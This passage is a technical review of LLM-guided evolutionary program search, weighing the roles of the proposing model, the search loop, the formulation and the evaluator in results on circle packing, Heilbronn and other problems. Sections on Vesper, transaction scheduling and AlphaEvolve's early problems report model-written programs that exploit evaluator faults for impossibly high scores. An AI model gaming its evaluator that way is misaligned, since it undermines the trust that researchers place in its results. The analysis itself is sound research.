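The two Qwen models give the cleanest comparison because they are similar in size, had equal budgets and made 100 runs per problem. Replacing the older one with the newer one added 15 points in circle packing, 32 on the Heilbronn problem and less than one on the autocorrelation inequality. The two larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Across all four models, the gap between the best and worst is 67 points on the Heilbronn problem and about two on the inequality. A single figure for the model's contribution would hide this variation between problems, which appears even within one study that used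 the same loop throughout.

The larger GPT-OSS model did slightly worse than the smaller one on every problem, but it had half as many samples, which Gupta and colleagues chose to limit costs. The table therefore doesn't show which of the two is better. The comparison between Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B is clearer, because GPT-OSS-20B did better on all three problems with a fifth of the samples.

The choice of loop also mattered, but usually less. On the Heilbronn problem, Qwen3-4B scored 56.1 with the simple loop but averaged 43.9 when the researchers picked one of their loops at random and ran it five times. For GPT-OSS-20B in circle packing, the same two scores were 98.6 and 97.8. A badly chosen loop could lower the weaker model's score more, which fits Ono Filho's results. However, averages over randomly chosen loops do not show how much the best loop could raise a score.

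A stronger model may also matter more late in a search than early on. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden block. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first 100 attempts on each problem, then replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In their experience, the cheaper models could design a basic program, but only a stronger one could get close to the known upper bounds. They did not run a full search with only the cheaper models, so some of the later progress may have come from the extra attempts.

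### Proposers that learn during the search

In all these experiments, the model stays the same throughout a run. Some newer systems train it during the search, usually with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The proposing model at the end of such a run therefore differs from the one at the start.

EvoTune (Surina et al., 2025) alternates between a FunSearch-style search and training the model on the programs found so far. It found better programs sooner than the same search with a frozen model on bin packing and other standard optimization tasks. ThetaEvolve (Wang, Su et al., 2025) applied a similar approach to open mathematical problems. In tests with two small models on four problems, the system with training consistently beat the same system without it. The trained models also progressed faster on problems they had not been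 trained on, which suggests that they had learned some general skill at improving programs as well as the details of a particular answer.

Both comparisons hold the original model and the search fixed, so they are good evidence that training helps. But training makes it harder to divide the credit between the model and the loop, because the loop chose the programs for the prompts, the evaluator's scores became training rewards, and the resulting changes to the model improved its next proposals. Testing the trained model in a fresh loop would measure its final skill, much of which the earlier search had produced. Training also uses compute, so matching the number of samples does not match the total compute used.

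TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) takes this further by training an open model on one problem at a time. The goal is a single outstanding solution, so it does not matter if the model becomes worse at everything else. The system also chooses which program to develop by estimating each program's promise from its own score and its descendants, with a bonus for programs it has seldom tried.

Gupta and colleagues tested this search rule without the training. Choosing parents by their descendants, with a bonus for neglected programs, helped in some combinations of model and problem, especially on the Heilbronn problem. The other parts of the TTT-Discover search, such as developing several programs at once, brought no consistent improvement and sometimes undid the earlier gains. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 30 loops was reliably better than the simple one across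 all twelve combinations. TTT-Discover's results may therefore come from its training, but the study did not run that training, and the model, the number of samples or the problem's formulation could also explain them.

### Proposers that run their own experiments

Using a coding agent as the proposer also makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the search loop's. FunSearch's model cannot run its code before submitting it, whereas a coding agent can write a program, run it, examine the results and revise it several times, so each submission can itself be the result of a small search.

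In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much these private experiments help. Their system assigns an agent to each island. The agent keeps one long conversation and can run up to ten test scripts before each submission. They compared it with an identical agent that could not run tests, and with the open-source OpenEvolve, which requests each program in a single call. One of the tasks was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a rule must place each before the next arrives. The table shows the percentage by which the average number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

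| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with experiments | 3.42 | 4.46 | 3.70 |
| Agent without experiments | 5.54 | 6.30 | 5.98 |
| Single requests (OpenEvolve) | 5.74 | 5.54 | 6.13 |

Allowing experiments lowered the excess by 1.8 to 2.3 points with every model, while changing the model within any one row moved it by about one point at most. The agent without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve, so the long conversation and the freedom to choose which program to edit seem to have added little by themselves. Each entry is based on five runs, and a job-scheduling task showed the same general pattern. All three models are from the cheap, fast class, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model as strong as Opus 5, which might predict more of what an experiment would reveal.

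In one search, an agent using GLM generated 400 sequences of items before its first submission and measured where the standard rule wasted space. It found that 58 percent of the waste was in bins with gaps too small for any item. From this it estimated how much space a bin with a given gap would eventually waste, turned the estimates into a placement rule and adjusted the rule numerically on its own sequences. The submission cut the excess from 6.55 to 5.39 percent. The model proposed the measurement and wrote the code, but running the code produced the estimates and tuned the numbers. An ablation that removes the agent's test tool also removes all of that computation.

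The agent with experiments usually matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 formal evaluations, whereas OpenEvolve used up to 180. But this count leaves out the agent's private tests, and in the example the agent tried its rule on four times as many sequences as the hidden evaluation set contained. It is fairer to compare results by money spent on the model. For the same spending, the agent did better than OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen, and about equally well with GLM. It also did better than the agent without experiments at equal cost in bin packing, but in scheduling its advantage took more spending to appear.

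Peng and colleagues found a similar division of labor in equation discovery, where the agent could see the training data. When it could run its own experiments, the agent recovered the structure of 11 out of 12 equations, compared with six when it could not. It made 316 submissions with experiments and 3,988 without, apparently because without them it had to use the formal evaluator for tests it could otherwise run itself. Each method had only one run per equation.

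Comparisons of complete systems show larger differences, but the causes are harder to identify. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested a cheap and an expensive OpenAI model in both OpenEvolve and the paper's own agent system, Vesper. Each search had 40 million tokens to pack 26 circles into a square, scored by the sum of their radii. The results below come from the simplest version of Vesper.

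| | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | GPT-5.2-codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 2.48092 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper | 2.63586 | 2.63599 |

Switching to the more expensive model raised the score by 0.061 in OpenEvolve and by 0.0001 in Vesper. Switching from OpenEvolve to Vesper raised it by 0.155 with the cheap model and by 0.095 with the expensive one. The better model added almost nothing to the stronger system, much as the loop added almost nothing to a strong model in Ono Filho's study. In both cases the reason may well be that little room for improvement remained, since both Vesper results slightly exceed AlphaEvolve's on a problem where records now differ only in the later decimal places. Each score is the better of only two runs. The costs make the advantage of agents harder to dismiss, because Vesper with the cheap model cost $42, while OpenEvolve with the expensive one cost $245 and scored much lower.

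In the versions of Vesper that checked for cheating, between 8 and 17 percent of the expensive model's programs exploited faults in the evaluator, compared with none of the cheap model's. Without the check, some of the expensive model's programs scored above ten billion. A stronger proposer is more likely to exploit such faults, so replacing the model without changing the evaluator can make selection worse.

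If an agent already searches before it submits, an outer loop may have less to do. Smith (2026) tested this in *The Little Scientist* with agents that wrote programs to find the DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The original system made its agent state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. Smith removed or changed parts of this procedure to create ten versions of the loop, and compared each with the best of 15 independent agent runs.

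Seven of the ten versions of the search procedure failed to beat independent runs with a stripped-down prompt. The full procedure averaged 0.794 on the test that guided the search, below the 0.846 expected from 15 independent runs, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version, a bare loop that supplied only the problem, the interface, a baseline and the last attempt, averaged 0.890. Its advantage came partly from fitting the test and disappeared on real genomic data not used in the search, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best from the independent runs scored 0.876.

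Smith concludes that the agents were sampling and recombining what the model had learned in training. The equal scores on the genomic data fit this explanation, but a limit in the task or the data could also explain them. One run of an evolutionary system reached 0.882 on the same data, but further runs did not reproduce that score. If the limit comes from what the model learned, a model with different training should stop improving at a different score. Smith's comparison did not test this, because every agent used the same model, GLM-4.7.

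## What selection adds to repeated sampling

In Smith's experiments, most versions of the search loop did no better than independent runs. Lange and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with ShinkaEvolve when they compared three ways of choosing the parent, the program that the model edits next. Best-of-*n* always uses the starting program. Hill climbing always uses the highest-scoring program so far. Weighted sampling, ShinkaEvolve's own rule, favors programs with high scores and few offspring. On the 26-circle packing problem, best-of-*n* made the slowest progress, hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, and weighted sampling kept improving.

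This is evidence that the search loop helps, but it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is, because Lange and colleagues describe the outcome in words and a graph without stating how many runs each method had or how long the runs lasted. Their main circle-packing search used 150 proposals. They write that the ordering holds "across all tasks", but the graph covers only circle packing.

ShinkaEvolve also takes the poor result of best-of-*n* as evidence for choosing parents by score. But best-of-*n* neither builds on earlier programs nor selects among them, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Picking parents uniformly at random from the stored programs would build on earlier work without favoring high scores. The system can run this way, but the ablation doesn't include it.

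Stronger selection can't explain why weighted sampling beat hill climbing, because hill climbing already selects by score as strictly as possible. With the settings of the main circle-packing run, the chance of choosing program *i* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(F_i-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+N_i},$$

where *F* is the program's score, *m* is the median score and *N* is the number of offspring. If the scores enter as plain sums of radii, a program 0.01 above the median is only 5 percent likelier to become a parent than a median program with as many offspring. A program with no offspring is twice as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with a single offspring. Late in a search, when good packings differ by less than 0.01, the rule mostly spreads attempts across the stored programs. Its advantage over hill climbing is therefore evidence for variety more than for choosing by score.

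### A loop that keeps one program

Three researchers at Oracle had much better results with hill climbing. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, describe a loop that stores a single program $x_t$ and its score $r_t^*$. In each round, the model writes *N* independent edits of that program and the evaluator runs them all. If *y* is the best edit and *r*(*y*) its score, the program for the next round is

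$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } r(y)\ge r_t^*,\\ x_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A new program that ties with the current best replaces it, so the search can drift between equally good programs. The loop has no islands, merging or novelty filter, and the model stays fixed. Beck and colleagues compared this loop with repeated sampling that makes the same number of edits, but always to the original program. The comparison measures what the search gains from starting each edit from the best program found so far.

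The experiments used three problems, each with a different open model. The first is the 26-circle packing. The second asks for a finite set of whole numbers that has many more differences than sums. The third, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, asks for a function with values between 0 and 1 whose largest overlap with any shifted copy of its complement is as small as possible. Each method had three runs per problem.

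| Problem | Model | Samples per run | Best Hill Sampling result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | 2.635983 | 2.635863 |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | OLMo-3.1-32B | 38,400 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 5,120 | 0.380898 | 0.380923 |

The circle-packing record took 14 rounds of 512 samples, 7,168 in all, and under five hours on eight H100 processors. It exceeds the best earlier published result without overlaps by less than a hundred-millionth, so the method's simplicity matters more than the score. In the three-run comparison, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score on circle packing. On the minimum overlap problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best result.

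Some of the best results in the table come from runs outside the comparison. The minimum-overlap result took 70 rounds of 512, seven times the comparison budget. The record circle-packing run gave each program 100 seconds, whereas the comparison runs normally allowed 5 seconds on a first pass. Beck and colleagues found that raising the limit from 5 to 20 seconds could improve results considerably. Many of these programs contain an inner optimizer, so the same code can find a better packing if it runs longer.

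On the sums and differences problem, every method reached the same top score, which Hill Sampling found by its second round. Beck and colleagues report this score as about 96 percent of AlphaEvolve's, but that figure overstates how close the methods came. Any set with as many sums as differences scores 1, and the top score here represents only 69 percent of AlphaEvolve's gain above 1.

The starting program was probably the cause. It searched for sets of integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and include integers in the millions. Small edits to the program didn't lead gradually to such sets, so keeping the best edit didn't help. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the starting code, switched to gpt-oss-20b and mentioned in the prompt that the known solution is sparse. The score rose to 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's, or 93 percent if only the gain over 1 is counted.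 That run changed both the model and the information it was given, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Beck and colleagues also tried accumulating progress in the model's weights instead of in a program. They used evolution strategies, which randomly change the weights and then shift them towards the changes that scored well. On circle packing, this raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score, and plain repeated sampling did better. Finding a record depends on a few exceptional programs, and training for a higher average may make those rarer. The result doesn't carry over directly to ThetaEvolve or TTT-Discover, which train their models by other methods.

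### How much of the disagreement comes from the budget

Lange and colleagues saw hill climbing stall on circle packing, but Beck and colleagues used it to set a record on the same problem. A single round of their method, Hill Sampling, makes more than three times as many edits as ShinkaEvolve's whole circle-packing search, and the record took 48 times as many edits as that search. Beck and colleagues say they were not trying to keep the number of samples low.

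A difference of that size could determine whether a search appears stuck or soon finds an improvement. Suppose 1 percent of edits improve the current best program. A hill climber can then expect one or two improvements over 150 proposals, and its progress will look flat most of the time. A round of 512 edits has a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one improvement. If only 0.2 percent of edits help, the chance is 64 percent for 512 edits and 26 percent for 150.

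But budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues' simple loop is also a hill climber. It had only 160 or 320 samples per run with the two GPT-OSS models, yet none of their 30 loops reliably beat it overall. The ShinkaEvolve ablation's result may have depended on its particular mix of models or on a few unlucky runs.

Deciding between these explanations would take repeated runs of hill climbing and weighted sampling with the same model, at both 150 and about 7,000 samples. Neither team reports such a test. Beck and colleagues did vary how often their loop replaces its stored program while keeping the total number of samples fixed. On the minimum overlap problem, replacing it after every 512 edits worked better than replacing it after every 64. Apparently, a search with plenty of samples can update rarely, as long as it chooses each new parent from a large batch.

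### Longer runs or more of them

Measuring how much luck affects such comparisons requires many runs of the same loop. Oved and colleagues at IBM Research tested OpenEvolve, which has islands and an archive, and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve. EvoX revises its own selection rule during the search. Each loop ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and GPT-5 mini as the proposer, for a total of 8,000 proposals per loop and task.

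From these records, Oved and colleagues calculated the best score to expect from any smaller number of runs. If $M_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th lowest of the *n* final scores, the expected best of *k* runs drawn at random from them is

$$E_k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,M_{(i)}.$$

The table gives this value for one run and for all forty. Higher is better on every task.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
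|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn triangles (× 100) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |
| Data broadcasting (× 1,000) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Language-model serving | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |

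EvoX rises from last to first on data broadcasting, the problem of planning cheap transfers of data to many destinations. On the Heilbronn problem, it takes the lead from AdaEvolve. The order on circle packing stays the same, but luck matters about as much as the choice of loop. Running OpenEvolve forty times instead of once raises the score by 0.076, while switching from OpenEvolve to EvoX raises the expected score of a single run by 0.067.

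The forty-run rankings are less certain than they look. When *k* equals *n*, the formula reduces to the highest score observed, so each forty-run figure is a single observation. Another forty runs might produce a different winner.

These comparisons test selection rules against each other, not against repeated sampling, which Oved and colleagues plot only as a reference curve. But the best split of a budget between fewer long runs and more short ones gives some indirect evidence. If a search gained nothing from its earlier programs, ten runs of 80 proposals would do as well as one run of 800. On data broadcasting with about 800 proposals, all three loops did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 iterations, so they evidently gained from building up programs over a long run.

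The results on the serving task seem mixed. With the same number of proposals, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. But OpenEvolve's better result with short runs matters little, because its expected score on this task rises by only 0.016 between one run and forty.

The transaction-scheduling scores are unreliable because the evaluator was faulty. A program receives 100 database transactions and must order them to finish quickly. The score is one million divided by one plus the total time. The evaluator checked that the scheduled transactions were in a valid order, but not that all 100 were included. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads, which cut the total time to 46 and produced the score of 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload.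 Only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction.

Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs used the extreme version of this trick. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900. At that average, AdaEvolve would have come last instead of first even in the single-run ranking. Three runs picked at random from the forty would have had about a 15 percent chance of including the trick. More runs expose faults in an evaluator, but they also make it more likely that the winning program exploits one. Choosing parents by score adds a further risk, because later edits are more likely to start from a program with a falsely high score. Repeated sampling might pick the same program as the winner, but later proposals wouldn't build on it.

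### Inheriting a program and seeing its failures

A loop usually gives the model both an earlier program to improve and information about how that program performed. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied the two separately. The model edited either the best candidate so far or always the starting candidate, and it saw no feedback, a few failed test cases or a summary of all the failures. Yang and Shi mention an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which included an equal-budget search that was random or kept returning to the starting candidate.

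Two of the seven main tasks involve code. One program must convert durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds, and the other must convert file sizes such as "10KB" into bytes. In the other five tasks, the model improves a written instruction for another language model. Each run allowed only 11 proposals for code tasks and seven for instruction tasks. The table shows accuracy on test cases not used in the search, averaged over ten runs with GPT-4.1 mini.

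| What the model edits | Feedback it sees | Time parser | Size parser | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting candidate | None | 0.633 | 0.738 | 0.515 |
| Starting candidate | Four failures | 0.562 | 0.767 | 0.633 |
| Starting candidate | Summary of all failures | 0.637 | 0.875 | 0.789 |
| Best candidate so far | Four failures | 0.963 | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Best candidate so far | Summary of all failures | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.928 |

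Better feedback and inheriting the best candidate are partial substitutes. With four failures as feedback, inheritance raises the average from 0.633 to 0.946. With a summary of all failures, it raises the average from 0.789 to 0.928. The fuller summary helps a model that keeps starting over, but once the model can build on its best candidate, the summary only speeds up the first two rounds and makes no clear difference to the final result.

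On the time parser, a model that always started over was less accurate when shown four failures than when given no feedback. It wrote code for the formats it had seen and handled fewer of the others. When the model started from its best program instead, the solved cases dropped off the list of failures and new ones took their place. Across the five tasks with room for improvement, the model saw between 46 and 86 percent of the search cases over a run this way. A model that started over saw the same four failures every time, which were at most a quarter of the cases.

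Inheritance therefore let the model keep its earlier text, see new failures and solve the task in several small steps. Yang and Shi acknowledge that they did not fully separate these three effects. They suggest a control that returns to the starting candidate but shows the model every failure the other search encountered. They also did not test a condition in which the model inherits a program without feedback. FunSearch comes close to that condition, since its prompts reveal little about the earlier functions except which one is better.

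Using a stronger model did not replace inheritance in these experiments. On three of the instruction tasks, changing the proposer from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 brought no clear gain, while inheritance with GPT-4.1 added 0.380. With Claude Haiku 5.5, inheritance added 0.222 across five tasks. But the tasks favored inheritance by design. In most of them, Yang and Shi left out of the starting candidate rules or category names that the model could learn only from failures. On two public benchmarks, inheritance added an average of 0.088, almost all of it from one that involves sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories.

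That banking task also shows how a loop can fail to store useful progress. The starting instruction contained none of the category names and scored zero. First edits that changed only the format of the answer also scored zero, and the loop discarded them because it accepted only strict improvements. Two of ten runs never scored above zero. Yang and Shi then added one sentence telling the model to copy facts from the feedback into the instruction. With inheritance, accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856, and the best instructions named nearly all 12 categories. Without inheritance, accuracy with the same sentence was only 0.317, because the model saw and copied the same four names each time. On the other public benchmark, where the starting instruction already listed every option, the extra sentence reduced accuracy by 0.061.

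*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares repeated sampling with a search loop for writing programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity between several services as signal quality changes. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, all from Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated sampling generated all 64 programs from the task description. The loop generated 16 that way, then made 48 edits, choosing parents at random from the four best programs and showing the model each parent's code, score and diagnostics.

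On 200 simulated signal patterns that the search had not used, the loop's programs averaged 0.327 and those from repeated sampling averaged 0.158. The standard deviations between runs were 0.192 and 0.160, so the difference is only about two standard errors. It probably reflects a real advantage, but its size is very uncertain. A rule written by the researchers scored much higher than both, at 0.613. The loop had both a parent program and feedback, which repeated sampling lacked, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

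A simpler version with two services gives an idea of what the search contributed. When one service's signal becomes too weak to meet its target, a good controller should release that service's capacity to the other. With one wording of the prompt, 13 of 20 initial programs proposed such a rule, but no wording produced the right threshold. None of the 144 programs written without feedback beat a fixed division of capacity. The evolutionary search found one that did, scoring 0.940 against 0.930 for the fixed division. The model proposed the right kind of rule without feedback, and the search found a threshold that worked by testing successive versions.

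### Which parts of the loop have support

The best-supported explanation is that selection stores progress. Building on an earlier program beat restarting from the initial one in circle packing, code writing and network control, with several models and budgets from 11 proposals to thousands. The exceptions are consistent with this explanation. Building on earlier programs added little where the model solved the task at the outset, and on the sums and differences problem, the initial program led the search away from good solutions.

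The evidence for selecting by score is weaker, because nearly all these experiments store progress and select by score at the same time. They lack a control that builds on randomly chosen working programs, like the sequential conditioned sampling that Gideoni and colleagues tested on nine problems. Beck and colleagues came close to this control on the minimum overlap problem when they replaced the single best program with a mixture of top-scoring programs and randomly chosen earlier ones. Performance fell, which supports strict selection, but only on one problem.

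On that problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding programs chosen because they differed from the best ones, and keeping 64 separate subpopulations for four steps before merging them. Neither helped, but the comparison ran for only ten rounds of 512 edits, so a search had little time to get stuck, and 512 independent edits already vary a good deal.

Lange and colleagues, by contrast, report a large gain on circle packing from ShinkaEvolve's filter against near-copies. Having a language model also judge whether programs were near-copies added only a little more. In Ono Filho's loop, a ban on duplicates ruined the laptop model's results on the same problem, so the benefit depends on how the filter works and on the rest of the loop. Budget may also matter, since a near-copy uses up a noticeable share of 150 proposals but hardly any of 7,000. Restarting the search is another way to get varied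 programs, and it needs no special machinery. In ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run, the two islands never exchanged programs because the migration rate between them was zero.

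## What people supply through the formulation, starting code and evaluator

Nearly all the experiments on models and loops described so far kept the formulation fixed. If *X* is the set of objects that a formulation lets programs output and *s* is a score to be minimized, no search can get below

$$s^*(X)=\inf_{x\in X} s(x),$$

the lowest value available in *X*, unless the evaluator is faulty. Adding objects to *X* can lower this limit but never raise it. A hint or a starting program leaves *X* unchanged and affects only which programs the model is likely to write. In principle, it changes how fast a search approaches the limit and not the limit itself. In practice budgets are finite, and the lack of a hint can stop a search well short of the limit.

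### One inequality, several formulations

Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of the formulation using the uncertainty inequality, a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. For an even function *f*, let *A*(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. Under certain conditions at zero, *f* and its transform can't both stop being negative very early, so the product of their two distances never falls below some constant. The product for any such function is an upper bound on that constant, and the aim is to find a function with a small product.

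AlphaEvolve used a formulation that Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger had published in 2017. Its functions have the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the *H* are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. Each such function is its own Fourier transform, so the evaluator only has to find where one function last changes sign. The requirement that *f*(0) = 0 fixes one of the four coefficients, and multiplying the function by a positive constant doesn't move its sign changes. That leaves two numbers to choose. The 2017 paper had reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.3521, where ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also stopped, as one would expect of any competent search over two numbers.

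Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients, which leaves six numbers to choose. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the largest would otherwise begin with a coefficient of 2²⁸ (about 268 million), and such polynomials had made the calculation unstable. On the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve, repeated sampling and sequential conditioned sampling all reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, roughly 20 times AlphaEvolve's gain with the old formulation.

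Other formulations give even better results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two co-authors gave AlphaEvolve a version from the literature that uses Laguerre polynomials. The program chooses the positions of double roots, where the curve touches zero without crossing it.

| What the program chooses | Search methods | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite coefficients, up to the fourth polynomial | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, both simple methods | 0.3521 |
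| Hermite coefficients, up to the eighth polynomial | ShinkaEvolve, both simple methods | 0.3482 |
| Six double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3283 |
| Twelve double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |

Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced a bound of 0.3102, which is better than even the last of these. Their proposed function may not be smooth enough for a setup based on double roots.

The table is good evidence that the formulation set the limit on this problem, but it covers only one small problem. When a search has only two or six numbers to choose, a tie between methods is weak evidence about their quality. On larger problems, some methods can fall far short of what the formulation permits. In the kissing problem, for example, the goal is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, all touching it without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of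 402 spheres and each of the simple methods found one of 438, while AlphaEvolve has found one of 593. Since the formulation permits 593, something else limited the other searches, perhaps their budgets, as AlphaEvolve's was probably much larger.

### Hints and starting code

Gideoni and colleagues also varied the help in the prompt while keeping the problem the same. To pack 26 circles into a unit square, a program must choose 52 coordinates for the centers and 26 radii. Once it has the centers, the best radii follow from a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably:

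$$\max \sum_i r_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le r_i\le u_i,\qquad r_i+r_j\le d_{ij},$$

where *u* is a center's distance from the nearest side and *d* is the distance between two centers. With a plain prompt, repeated sampling reached a total radius of 2.632 for $20. When the prompt included a ready-made function for this calculation, repeated sampling reached 2.63598 in 1,000 programs, which equals ShinkaEvolve's result. The model could have written the function itself, but now every sample could use it, and only the arrangement of the centers remained to be found.

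Expert code can also make a search worse. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs when it started from a crude program that placed tiny circles at fixed positions. When it started instead from the program that Lange and colleagues had used, which arranges the circles in rings and computes their largest possible radii, two of three runs ended with poorer packings. These are too few runs to rule out chance. If the two starting programs were equally good and two of the six runs failed, both failures would come from the expert program one time in five. The result is still plausible, because a loop that keeps editing its best program may never abandon the ring arrangement. The radius calculation is unlikely to be the cause, since a similar function had helped repeated sampling.

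Adding ShinkaEvolve's original prompt, which describes typical good and bad packings, brought the expert program back to three successes out of three. ShinkaEvolve's published result, which took 150 proposals, therefore drew on human knowledge of circle packing in both the code and the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues point out that Lange and colleagues compared this number of proposals with the published results of systems that used other prompts. Some of ShinkaEvolve's apparent efficiency advantage may therefore come from the hints.

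Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it, and that insightful advice almost always improved the results significantly. They didn't test this systematically across their 67 problems, but they give before-and-after comparisons for several of them.

One example concerns Nikodym sets in a plane over a finite field, a grid of *q*² points with its own arithmetic. For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set must contain some line through that point, except possibly the point itself, and the aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set. With no hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that about *q*^{3/2} points could be left out, but not how. For *q* = 10,201, *q*^{3/2} is about 11 times *q* log *q*. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed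 fraction of *q*^{3/2} points, and eventually matched the full number. The target may have led the model to use constructions from its training data, but nobody tested this.

Another problem was to find a good difference basis, which is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. Its score is the square of its size divided by *n*, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied correct code for Singer difference sets, a known construction.

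The third case shows how a useful hint can also restrict a search. The task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any *d*, the running total of every *d*-th term stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before its progress slowed. When advised to try sequences that are multiplicative, or nearly so, it reached 380 in the same time. In a multiplicative sequence, the entry for a product of two numbers with no common factor is the product of their entries. The hint nearly doubled the length, but it also pointed towards a family far from the optimum, since no strictly multiplicative sequence that meets the condition has more than 344 terms. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve tends to refine advice as far as it can while keeping the main idea, so at a realistic budget a strong hint can act much like a narrower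 formulation.

The value of a better model also varied between problems. On an autocorrelation inequality that is quick to evaluate, Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs of a cheap model with 20 runs of one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed only about twice as many calls, so running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, costing a few dollars in total. But on Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, possibly because the cheap models added variety.

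### Scores that guide and scores that mislead

The evaluator also determines whether a search can recognize partial progress. Take the question of whether seven infinite cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number that touch, but it gives no credit for a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues had the search minimize

$$L=\sum_{i<j}(2-d_{ij})^2$$

instead, where *d* is the distance between the axes of two cylinders of radius 1. This falls smoothly as the cylinders approach the right positions. AlphaEvolve reduced it to about 10⁻²³ within two hours, which is zero for practical purposes. With eight cylinders it got stuck at 0.003, in line with the belief that seven is the maximum.

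For some ideas, an evaluator has no obvious way to give partial credit. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce a published arrangement of 592 spheres for the 11-dimensional kissing problem. The model had the text of the original article, but the work still took about 20 exchanges, and intermediate versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. A loop that selects by score would have dropped the idea long before the code was correct, but the person guiding the model knew that the construction worked and kept going.

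Evaluators can also reward the wrong thing. In their first AlphaEvolve problem, Georgiev and colleagues let the model propose any mathematical function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the numerical integration and received an impossibly high score. They write that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. This smaller search space is better because it excludes functions that the evaluator can't measure properly. FunSearch's skeleton similarly restricts the search, so that everything it builds is a valid cap set.

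Another loophole came from a geometric mistake in the evaluator. The problem was to find the lowest possible density of triangles in a network for every density of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimize. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, and a straight line across a bulge runs below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made the measured area smaller than the true minimum.

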